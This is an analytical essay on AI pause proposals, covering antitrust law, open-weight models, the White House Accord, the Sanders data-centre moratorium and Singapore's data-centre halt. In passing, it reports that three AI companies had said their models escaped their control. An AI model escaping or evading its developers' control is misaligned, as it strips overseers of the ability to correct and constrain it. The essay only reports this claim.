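The timing is weak evidence, because almost any large announcement in 2026 by a company planning to list that year would have come close to the listing. Although telling people that a product may soon be able to improve itself is a kind of advertising, telling future shareholders that the company might stop developing it is unlikely to help sell shares.

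Some evidence also suggests that the labs will make sacrifices. Anthropic committed to the first step of Amodei's plan without waiting for anyone else, and promised evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, as Constantin reported. OpenAI had already met Sacks's challenge by pausing weeks before he made it, and it paused again eight days after he did.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports much of Amodei's policy, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes sacrifices its own interests to do the right thing and sometimes does not. He also argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages other companies to race.

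The weak point in Anthropic's position is that it gives up nothing by offering to pause until other companies accept. If they refuse, it carries on and has a good reply to its critics. If they accept, everyone stops while Anthropic is ahead. Amodei was open about this, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Critics could quote that line as an admission of self-interest, but he would also have to say it to persuade competitors and the US government to take part.

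The heads of the laboratories may have been trying to protect the whole industry rather than to beat each other. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms, such as the compulsory pause that Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for. That motive would explain why the heads of four rival companies endorsed the same essay on the same day. A plan to lock in Anthropic's lead would not explain it, because the other three would have been agreeing to stay behind.

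### What the front-runner would keep

Working out the effects of each design is easier than proving motives. The table below shows a front-runner's lead after six months over two followers, one that starts eight months behind and one that starts three months behind. It assumes that nobody stockpiles research to use later.

| What happens for six months | Lead over the first follower | Lead over the second follower |
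|---|---|---|
| The front-runner stops alone | 2 months | Lost; the follower is 3 months ahead |
| Everyone stops where they are | 8 months | 3 months |
| A ceiling at the front-runner's level | 2 months | 0 |
| Everyone continues at half speed | 8 months of work, which now take 16 | 3 months of work, which now take 6 |

Pausing alone is the worst outcome for the leading lab, and the only one in which a rival overtakes it. If all the labs pause together, the leading lab keeps its whole lead. It gives up six months of new products, but it also saves the cost of training them and can sell its best model for longer before a better one appears.

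Halving everyone's speed suits a front-runner best, because it still has new products to sell while each follower needs twice as long to cover the same ground. Amodei's proposal to limit the rate of progress seems closest to this arrangement, which gives the critics a better argument than the date of a share filing.

However, the effect of a speed limit depends heavily on what it applies to. A limit on AI systems that build their own successors would first constrain the developer with the best ones, presumably the front-runner. A follower that still relies on human researchers would not be affected for some time. Such a limit could therefore close the gap, while a general speed limit would preserve it.

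An entry freeze does not fit in the table because its effect depends on who owns the chips, and Anthropic rents most of its chips.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

American antitrust law hinders agreements that would protect a front-runner. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains how a court might apply it to a pause.

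The court would first look for an agreement. A company that decides on its own to stop, as OpenAI did, has made no agreement with a competitor, so section 1 does not apply.

If there is an agreement between competitors, the court usually judges it under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harm. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, so the court condemns them without hearing any justification. The best known is price-fixing. Another is an output restriction, in which competitors agree to limit what they produce or develop. An agreement among AI companies to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like an output restriction.

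The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, that courts ordinarily treat such restrictions as illegal per se. It applied the rule of reason instead because sports teams have to agree on some things to hold games at all, but the NCAA still lost. AI companies would find it harder to persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, because they can make their products without agreeing with each other.

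If a court did apply the rule of reason, a company would want to argue that the pause made people safer, but *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a serious obstacle to that argument. The engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so competitors could not defend themselves by arguing that competition is dangerous in their industry.

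Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not their customers. That distinction is imperfect, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Even a company with a good case would face years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general whom a friendly federal administration cannot stop.

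### How the legal risk varies

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most developed scheme for a joint pause. Under it, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers investigate the problem, reduce the danger, and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. The front-runner would probably fail a test first because it has the most capable model, but the others could not overtake it while it paused.

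Alaga and Schuett describe several versions of coordinated pausing, and Felstead compares their legal risk. In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under pressure from the public. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement, but the front-runner may end up stopping alone. In a formal version, the developers sign an agreement to pause, which a court could well find illegal per se.

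In a third version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend because the developers have no contract with each other, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.

Firm commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause work, but in an antitrust case they are also evidence that rivals had an agreement and of what was in it. Antitrust law therefore pushes the companies towards a voluntary pause, in which the most cautious laboratory loses most.

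On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argued that the companies had agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, and that this would make paid subscriptions worth less. The case looks hard to win on those facts, because statements such as Musk's "Dario is right" fall short of a contract. But the suit came within a week of the essay, and it is likely to discourage companies from writing down actual terms.

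Amodei had asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting. Labs cannot get an individual exemption in Europe because Brussels stopped granting them in 2004, as Constantin noted. American regulators could announce in guidance that they will judge good-faith safety work under the rule of reason, as a Lawfare article suggested in March. This would help with federal regulators but would not bind the states or private plaintiffs.

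A law requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would remove most of the legal problem, because developers obeying a statute are not conspiring. It would also bind developers that had refused to sign any agreement. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The AI Futures Project, a research group, believes the US government could already require American companies to pace development, but a commenter on its blog replied that no existing law allows this.

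The companies could still try to shape the thresholds in a statute. A leading lab that cannot lawfully agree with its rivals on the terms of a pause can lobby for terms that suit it. Even the subscribers suing the companies say they do not object to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

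## Why open-weight developers and smaller firms oppose a freeze

Companies that would lose from a pause can lobby too. The best-organised opposition in 2026 came from companies that release open-weight models, build products on them or sell the chips that run them. Their campaign began as a defence of open models and had little to do with pauses. The July release of Kimi K3, a cheap model, prompted it while the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

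Microsoft then organised an open letter to policymakers, as Willison describes. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text, dated 24 July, and its first 25 signers. The signers argued that startups, universities and public institutions can build on open-weight models without training one from scratch or paying frontier prices for every task. They said customers can also keep their data and improvements to themselves, so no supplier can lock them in. They argued that having only a few closed models would reduce competition and make a failure in any one of them more damaging. They asked the government to widen access to compute for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

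They never mentioned a pause, but a freeze on new frontier models would be a restriction of the kind they opposed, and it could hurt open-weight developers more than most. A closed laboratory can keep charging for access to its existing model during a freeze. An open-weight developer has given its model away, and any cloud company can compete with it to host the model. The developer's income probably depends more on its next release, which a freeze might forbid.

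Other critics have applied the argument directly to pauses. After Anthropic raised the idea of a joint pause in June, Francesco Bianchi, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, said that asking to freeze the status quo is convenient for a market leader, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, thought that frontier companies worry about open weights because open weights threaten the profits on frontier models. If those companies scared others into banning open weights, he argued, the natural next step would be to allow only "trusted developers". The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams* likens Senator Sanders's proposed pause to India's License Raj and calls it a regulatory moat for incumbents.

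The critics argue that a threshold could block open models once they get near the frontier, that large firms could bear the cost of compliance more easily, and that incumbents could help write the rules. The evidence is much better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

### What the signers sell

The open letter warns against concentrating AI in a few hands, but many of its signers are very large companies. The longer list of signers in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, four of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. It also includes CoreWeave and the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

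Companies that sell or rent chips gain when models are cheap. A business that runs an open model has to buy hardware or rent it in the cloud, and no large part of that spending goes to a closed laboratory. The signers wrote of AI spreading into "billions of everyday tasks", which would require many chips. A freeze on training would directly reduce chip sales, so Nvidia would have reason to oppose one even if the freeze didn't affect competition between laboratories.

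Other signers want cheap models. DoorDash, Uber and Pinterest signed, as did hundreds of software companies that could not afford to train a frontier model. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the first 25 signers, argues in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that free code lowers research costs, makes companies easier to start and combats market concentration. This is plausible, though a firm that invests in startups could be expected to argue it.

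OpenAI's signature is harder to explain. Two days before the date on the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two laboratories' shared position put them at odds with researchers, startups and advocates of open models. OpenAI added its name after the letter came out. Signing required very little of it, because no signatory promised to release a model or lend chips to a startup.

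Anthropic did not sign, and it has the opposite commercial interest. Business customers were still paying premium prices for its models in late July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and a free model of nearly the same quality threatens those prices. So almost everyone in this dispute was arguing for the policy that would earn them the most money. That is a reason to examine how each mechanism would work and to give little weight to who supports it.

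### Thresholds and weights that nobody can recall

A rule that sets the same terms for open and closed models can still exclude open ones. Suppose a pause ends with a rule that developers may release models above some level of capability only if they can monitor use, fix faulty safeguards and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A closed laboratory can meet these conditions because the model stays on machines it controls, but an open-weight developer can't meet any of them after release. The signers of the July letter conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

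This is also a good reason for regulators to leave a larger margin of safety for open models by setting a lower ceiling. If a regulator wrongly approves a closed model, the developer can switch it off the next day, but copies of an open model will stay on thousands of computers indefinitely.

Suppose a pause caps closed models at the leader's current level and open models at the level the leader reached four months earlier. An open-weight developer that starts only three months behind the leader, as Moonshot was in December 2026, is already above the open-model cap. Its existing weights stay in circulation, but it cannot release better ones, and the best open model stays three months behind the leader for as long as the rule lasts.

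Moonshot might not lose much, because it could train a better model, keep the weights private and sell access. A freeze would do more harm to open models than to the companies that make them, and the most harm to the startups and universities that rely on free weights.

Some companies have already chosen to keep their open models behind the frontier without a pause. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* reports that OpenAI approved its open model GPT-OSS partly because it was weaker than closed models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5, which followed two days later. Meta, which has long championed open models, delayed its largest one, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models behind paywalls. If American companies would keep their best models closed anyway, a limit on the capabilities of open models would affect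 American users less than it first appears. Chinese developers have been the ones closing the gap between open and closed models, so the limit would mostly bind them, if anyone could enforce it in China.

A pause that only sets a ceiling would stop the leading developer first, so supporters of open models could reasonably welcome it if open and closed models faced the same ceiling.

In one of the critics' own examples, a government block clearly did not protect the leading developer. Bret Swanson, in the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, recounts how Anthropic warned that its model Mythos was a dangerous cyber-weapon and the White House responded by blocking Fable, a supposedly safer version. A month later, Swanson writes, cheap Chinese open-source models may nearly match Fable's cyber capabilities. He suspects regulatory capture that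 "cements one or two current leaders and blocks upstarts", but here the government blocked Anthropic's product while the upstarts carried on. They had caught up less than Swanson thought, since government testers found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

Critics of pauses also disagree about who would gain an advantage. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that a pause would take the technological lead away from people defending computer systems and eventually let attackers catch up. Attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, Londoño points out, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead. This argument assumes that followers close the gap during a pause. Jennifer Huddleston, also at Cato, warns in *Open Source AI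 May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) that policy preventing competitive open models from developing in the United States would harm the American industry's global position. In that case, American followers would lose ground, presumably to foreign ones.

Both can be right, since an attacker can use a Chinese model while an American startup obeys an American rule. But a critic cannot consistently claim that the same pause will let the leader's rivals catch up and also lock in its lead over them.

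A freeze also cannot take away the open models users already have, because nobody can recall released weights. During a pause, businesses could keep running and adapting the last open models, paying only for computing. The closer those models were to the frontier when the pause began, the harder it would be for the leader to raise its prices. If a pause had begun in late 2026, the leader would have had a fairly close free competitor throughout. Supporters of a pause would see it as a problem that open weights can't be recalled, since people could keep improving the models privately, where inspectors would struggle to find them.

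### Amodei's answer

Dario Amodei replied to the open letter on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website, *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do little for safety, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been the aim.

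Amodei also wanted tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models are riskier. Amodei added that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

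The exemption works well for most small firms, which are nowhere near the frontier, but it does less for open-weight developers at the frontier. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so a sensible tester would judge an open model by what it can do without them. A closed model could pass the same test with its safeguards in place. Above some level of capability, mandatory testing might therefore work much like a ban on open weights, even though nobody had called for one. Amodei pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open models safer and, if it works, might allow them to pass.

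Distillation could matter even more to a follower during a pause. Amodei says distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring it to within a few months. The open letter's signers defended distillation as an ordinary technique, but they accepted, as did Amodei, that unlawful copying deserves targeted legal remedies. If a crackdown halved a follower's rate of improvement, a follower eight months behind would close only three months of the gap during a six-month ceiling, and finish five months behind instead of two. A government that combined a ceiling with a distillation crackdown and tighter chip controls would preserve much of the leader's advantage, which a ceiling alone would reduce.

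Amodei's main disagreement with the signers was about defence. They had argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness helps more people find and fix flaws. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, above all in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Neither side offered much evidence. If Amodei is right about biology, a stricter threshold for open models would be worth having even if it entrenches Anthropic, and competition policy would have to address the harm to competition. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* takes a similar view. It finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but notes that restricted access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

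### What Europe's data protection law did to small vendors

Regulation is said to favour large firms because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $5 million audit takes 10% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 million, but 0.05% at one that earns $10 billion. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) applies this argument to American privacy law, where more than 20 states have passed their own comprehensive standards and a small company cannot spread the cost of following them all. It also cites a 2022 study that found 33% fewer new apps entering the European market under burdensome privacy rules.

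The best-known evidence on concentration comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) compared the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement before and after enforcement began. They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the vendors' market shares, a total that rises when large vendors take share from small ones.

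In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors than small ones, and concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data and from Google- and Facebook-owned vendors gaining relative share. The overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most.

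The small vendors lost share because their customers dropped them, not just because they could not afford lawyers. A website that could get into trouble over a vendor's mistakes had reason to prefer a well-known vendor. AI customers might well do the same. A hospital or bank choosing a model under a new safety regime could pick Google over a small open-weight developer because Google seemed less likely to cause legal trouble, even if both complied fully.

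The GDPR differs from a pause in other ways too. It applied to small firms as well as large ones and required continuing work. A ban on frontier training would not restrict most small firms, and complying would cost little because it mainly means not training frontier models. The costs would come from inspections during the pause and from the licences, tests and audits that a developer might need before restarting. The GDPR study is therefore better evidence about the rules that follow a pause than about the pause itself.

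Concentration among web vendors took up to seven months to return to its old level, which is slightly worrying for small firms. A six-month pause with new compliance rules could end before a similar recovery was complete, and a small company that lost its customers in the first week might not survive that long. But the effect in AI could be slower to appear and slower to fade, because replacing the AI model at the centre of a bank's software is harder than changing a website's advertising vendor.

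An exemption for less capable models would spare the smallest developers, and it has broader support than the argument over open weights suggests. Even The Daily Wire, which opposes a pause, accepts guardrails for the largest frontier models. But an exemption shifts the burden to developers just above the threshold. A mid-sized laboratory whose next model would cross it has to pay for a compliance department when it can least afford one, and may decide to stay small. The leaders would then face fewer challengers, even without a rule against competing with them.

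### The White House Accord and the firms inside it

Axios reported that David Sacks and other critics also accused supporters of safety rules for open models of regulatory capture. The charge holds only if the large companies have influence over the rules, and they had some by the autumn of 2026.

The close relationship between government and industry comes from a legitimate concern for national security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a governance framework that opens with the danger of AI accelerating its own development. It argues that the framework shifts AI policy from consumer protection and competition towards national security, with the state in the main role and incumbents as indispensable partners. Under such an arrangement, competition authorities have less to do, though they are the officials most likely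 to notice entrenchment.

Voluntary rules make the problem harder to see. The Federation of American Scientists notes that companies face no enforceable penalty for departing from the risk-assessment framework under Executive Order 14409, and that voluntary standards can offer little transparency about how they are made or whether anyone follows them. Small developers can hardly object to rules they haven't seen, and Londoño complained in a Cato Institute statement that the White House's testing framework was both voluntary and unpublished.

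On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

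A pause negotiated in Washington would probably start with the same people, although none of this is itself a pause. Because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, the auditors will presumably begin by looking at whatever controls each company already has. Those controls are then the obvious starting point for the standards. The six companies could end up with rules that describe what they already do, while a developer that works differently, for instance by publishing its weights, would have to change.

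The companies can also use the accord to reassure nervous customers and to argue that Congress need not act. But they have to pay for the audits and new teams, while smaller rivals outside the accord do not. So far, then, the accord has put the leaders at a cost disadvantage, whereas a barrier to entry would put the smaller firms at one.

The auditors get six rich clients. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the company. The firms that do the first audits will also know the most about how to do them, which will be valuable if audits become compulsory. They would then have an interest in keeping the requirements elaborate, whether or not the extra work made anyone safer.

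Government agencies gain information they might otherwise struggle to get, and influence over companies without waiting for Congress. Huddleston and DeHaven, in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, consider this the greater danger. They accept transparent voluntary frameworks for legitimate safety concerns, but fear that the government will gain the power to choose which AI companies win. The blocking of Fable suggests that this power would favour the companies the administration likes, which would not always include the leader. Large companies, however, have more ways to win the administration's approval.

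Five of the six companies, all except Anthropic, had signed the open-weight letter, so the membership does not suggest a plot against open models. But none of the six is a small developer. Mistral and Reflection, two of the letter's first signers, will have to follow any standard that spreads beyond the accord, without a comparable role in shaping it.

The accord's audit requirement could spread without a new law. Federal agencies could buy only from audited companies, insurers could charge unaudited ones more, or cautious customers could prefer audited companies, as European websites preferred Google in 2018. A developer outside the accord would then have to pay for an audit to sell anything. If a pause let only audited companies restart, a developer without an audit would still be waiting after the leaders had resumed work.

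## Stopping new data centres: the Sanders bill and Singapore's halt

Two members of Congress want the United States to stop building new data centres. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced a House version on 24 June.

### What the bill would stop

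The bill forbids anyone to start or continue building an AI data centre, or to upgrade one, until Congress passes certain laws. A site counts as an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. Even a site not used for AI counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts (roughly the average demand of 16,000 American homes) and has either liquid cooling or racks that can take at least 20 kilowatts each.

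The ban covers construction already under way, so work on unfinished sites would stop too. The ban on upgrades could matter just as much. The bill treats equipment such as server racks as part of the data centre, so replacing old chips with newer ones would probably count as an upgrade.

The moratorium has no end date and lasts until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly declares it over. Under those laws, federal officials would have to approve AI products before release, AI companies would have to share their wealth with the American people, and the government would need policies to prevent AI from displacing workers. Any data centre built or upgraded afterwards would need the consent of the communities it affects. It would also have to create union jobs, take no subsidy, and avoid raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

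The wealth-sharing term would not help weaker developers, because the benefit goes to the public. It also takes effect only when the moratorium ends. Until then, data centre owners would keep whatever they earned from the shortage, which would give them a reason to lobby against the laws that would end the moratorium. The terms on utility bills, consent, jobs and subsidies apply only to later construction and upgrades, so an old data centre could keep a cost advantage over a new one for years afterwards.

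The bill would also require the Commerce Department, from the day it became law, to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres or other large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country could qualify at first, because the United States itself has not passed such laws. The ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China, making it far broader than existing American export controls.

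The Associated Press's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) still listed the Senate version as pending in committee, with no action since the day Sanders introduced it.

The Sanders bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On 17 November, a group of House Democrats called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls how bills reach the House floor. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reported that Hawley, a Republican senator, had called for a data-centre moratorium days earlier. But the bill will expire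 with the present Congress in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could also veto it.

### Sanders's demands to pause the models themselves

A construction freeze slows AI only gradually. On 10 August, Sanders (2026) sought a faster halt by writing to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and telling them to pause. He quoted each company's past promise to stop if its models became too dangerous.

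Sanders did not send the letter to Google or Elon Musk's AI company. He presumably chose the three companies that received it because each had reported that its models had escaped its control. But if all three had complied, Google would have carried on with more chips than anyone else.

An international pause would avoid that problem. In *Yes, we must hit the pause button on AI*, an op-ed for Fox News on 1 September, Sanders urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to negotiate an agreement at their meeting later that month. He compared this to Reagan and Gorbachev's negotiations over nuclear arms. The Rundown AI's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News* pointed out that Sanders had not specified how governments would define and enforce the pause.

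On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, unveiled a second bill. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), it would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Developers with less advanced systems could presumably keep improving them, so this pause looks more like a ceiling on capability than a freeze on entry.

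The permanent ban could hurt the leaders more than the pause would. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, defines superintelligence broadly enough to include systems that merely match human performance across many kinds of task, and calls for the new department to supervise the destruction of such systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said on 3 September that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If regulators agreed, the ban could have the reverse effect of grandfathering, with OpenAI losing its best product while weaker rivals kept theirs.

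### What a building freeze does to owners and tenants

The Sanders bill would keep new entrants out by stopping new data centres. Owners of existing data centres would keep them, but could not build more either.

Data-centre capacity was already scarce in the first half of 2026, when only 1.4% of it stood empty in the main American markets, according to the property firm CBRE (Vincent, 2026). A further 38 gigawatts was due online in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The bill would stop whatever part of that was unfinished, and tenants would have to compete for the rest.

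Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could raise their prices, but they would also have unfinished buildings and the debt that financed them. A company whose sites are mostly complete would be much better off than one that had borrowed for sites opening next year. If replacing chips counts as a banned upgrade, the existing chips would also age, and after a few years their owners would hold a large share of a shrinking supply of computing capacity.

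OpenAI and Anthropic would keep the chips they rent until their contracts ran out. Then they would have to bid against everybody else, and Anthropic would be bidding partly for chips owned by Google, a direct competitor. In a growing market, Google has little reason to refuse a good customer, since it can build more data centres. Under a freeze, its own researchers couldn't use any chips it rented to Anthropic. Google might still prefer the rental income, but Anthropic would depend on its decision.

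A newcomer could rent at the higher price or build something small enough to escape the bill's definition. A 5-megawatt site would fall below the bill's power threshold, but regulators might still consider it "at scale", and that uncertainty alone might deter a lender. The shortage would also affect ordinary businesses. Crimmins (2026) warns IT departments that have built AI into their work about this in *Data center moratoriums are sweeping the nation*.

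Chipmakers would lose the most. Nvidia could not sell to new American data centres, probably could not sell upgrades to old ones, and could export almost nothing.

### Singapore's halt, 2019 to 2022

Singapore has already tried a freeze on new data centres, because of concerns about land and energy, not AI. Over five years the government had approved 14 data centres on state industrial land, with 768 megawatts of capacity, two and a half times as much as in the previous five years, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*. In 2019 it told the industry that it would pause the release of state land for data centres and halt their development on existing state land. Companies could still build sites authorised earlier, as Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk and GDS for 80MW data center trial* notes.

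Data centre space in Singapore became very hard to find. At the end of 2020, less than 5% of its colocation space (which operators rent to other companies) was vacant, compared with 13.9% across the main Asia-Pacific markets. CBRE attributed the low vacancy to the halt, according to EdgeProp's *Data centre net absorption doubled in 2020*. Mingtiandi's *Singapore tops APAC data centre markets in 2022* reported that vacancy was under 2% by late 2022. In mid-2024, two years after the halt ended, it was 1%, the lowest in the region (Cushman & Wakefield, 2024).

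All of these readings come from after the halt began, so they can't show how far vacancy fell because of it. Singapore was already popular with investors. Shortly before the halt, The Business Times' *Singapore's data centre market at a crossroads* (2019) reported that the city had attracted about US$550 million of the US$1.37 billion invested in data-centre property across the region. The halt's effect on rents is even harder to isolate. iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand* attributes higher prices to both crippled supply and strong demand, without separating their effects.

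Companies that already had space in Singapore were well placed. One was Equinix, an American operator with five data centres there.

In July 2022, the government replaced the halt with a competition for permits. Applicants had to propose between 10 and 60 megawatts and meet a strict energy-efficiency standard. A year later, the government awarded about 80 megawatts to four of more than 20 proposals, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). The winners were Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between the Australian operator AirTrunk and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

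The new capacity was small, about 8% of the roughly 1,000 megawatts that Rajah & Tann's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022) gives for the whole country in 2021. It was also slow to arrive. The Straits Times' *Equinix to build 6th data centre in Singapore with 348M investment* (2024) reported that Equinix expected to open its 20 megawatts in the first quarter of 2027, more than four years after the halt ended. Owners of existing data centres therefore had much longer than three years without new competition from the permit winners. An American freeze would presumably also delay competition after it ended, because developers would still have to build once they had permission.

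Singapore's total capacity still grew in the meantime, reaching 1,400 megawatts by May 2024, according to *Real Estate 2025* (Yip and Ng, 2025). If the two counts are comparable, most of the increase must have come from projects the government had approved before the halt. Letting those projects proceed therefore eased the shortage, but it gave the new space to companies that had applied in time.

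### How much building moved to Johor

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, began to attract data-centre operators after the 2019 halt, according to Rajah & Tann's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024). The Edge Singapore, citing Cushman & Wakefield's figures, reports that Johor had 200 megawatts in operation by the second half of 2023.

At its earlier rate of about 150 megawatts a year, Singapore would have approved roughly 460 megawatts during a three-year halt. Johor's 200 megawatts were less than half of that, and companies would have built some of that capacity anyway. Johor had plentiful land and cheaper power, as Rajah & Tann point out, and Malaysia offered full tax exemptions on data-centre investment.

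Data centre growth in Johor continued after the halt because Singapore kept its quotas tight. In the first half of 2025, customers took up 260 megawatts of capacity in Johor, according to the property firm Knight Frank, more than three times the total Singapore awarded in 2023. Vacancy had fallen to 1.1%, according to W.Media's *Johor data centers 99% taken up*. Knight Frank said that Singapore's limits had pushed global technology firms over the border and that Johor received most of the overflow. The relocation was therefore substantial, but it took years, and large international companies accounted for much of it.

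Singapore's halt is only a rough guide to the effects of an American moratorium. Singapore is a small part of the world market, so its halt could have little effect on the world price of computing. The United States is the largest part, and a freeze there would raise prices almost everywhere. The American bill would also stop work on half-built sites, which Singapore's halt did not, so the shortage would come sooner.

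The gains from a shortage also depend on who owns the data centres. Equinix rents out space and does not compete with its tenants to build frontier models, so a shortage brings it little beyond higher rent. Google and Microsoft also build models, and could use a shortage against their rivals.

### Permits and the License Raj

Anang Mittal, a former aide to Republican leaders in Congress, grew up in India while it was dismantling the License Raj, its post-independence system of permits and quotas. Its designers wanted to direct scarce capital and keep the rich from dominating a poor country. According to Mittal's article in The Daily Wire, big businesses survived by hiring lawyers and making friends in government, while the rules that protected small producers kept them too small to become serious exporters. Mittal expects an AI pause to favour big companies in the same way, because the government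 would have to define the banned activity and decide who deserves an exception, and it would depend on the largest companies for expertise.

The data-centre moratorium would offer no permits, so it would stop Amazon and a start-up alike from building. Mittal's comparison applies better to the period after the moratorium, when companies would need federal approval for their products and local consent for their buildings. It also applies to the Sanders and Casar bill, under which the new department would approve advanced systems before deployment.

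Singapore's contest gives Mittal some support. The government received more than 20 proposals of at least 10 megawatts each, over 200 megawatts in total, and awarded 80. When permits are that scarce, they are valuable in themselves, and a company with experienced staff and a long record in the country has an edge in getting one. Large companies also backed all four winning bids, but that proves little on its own, because small firms seldom build data centres of 10 megawatts or more under any rules.

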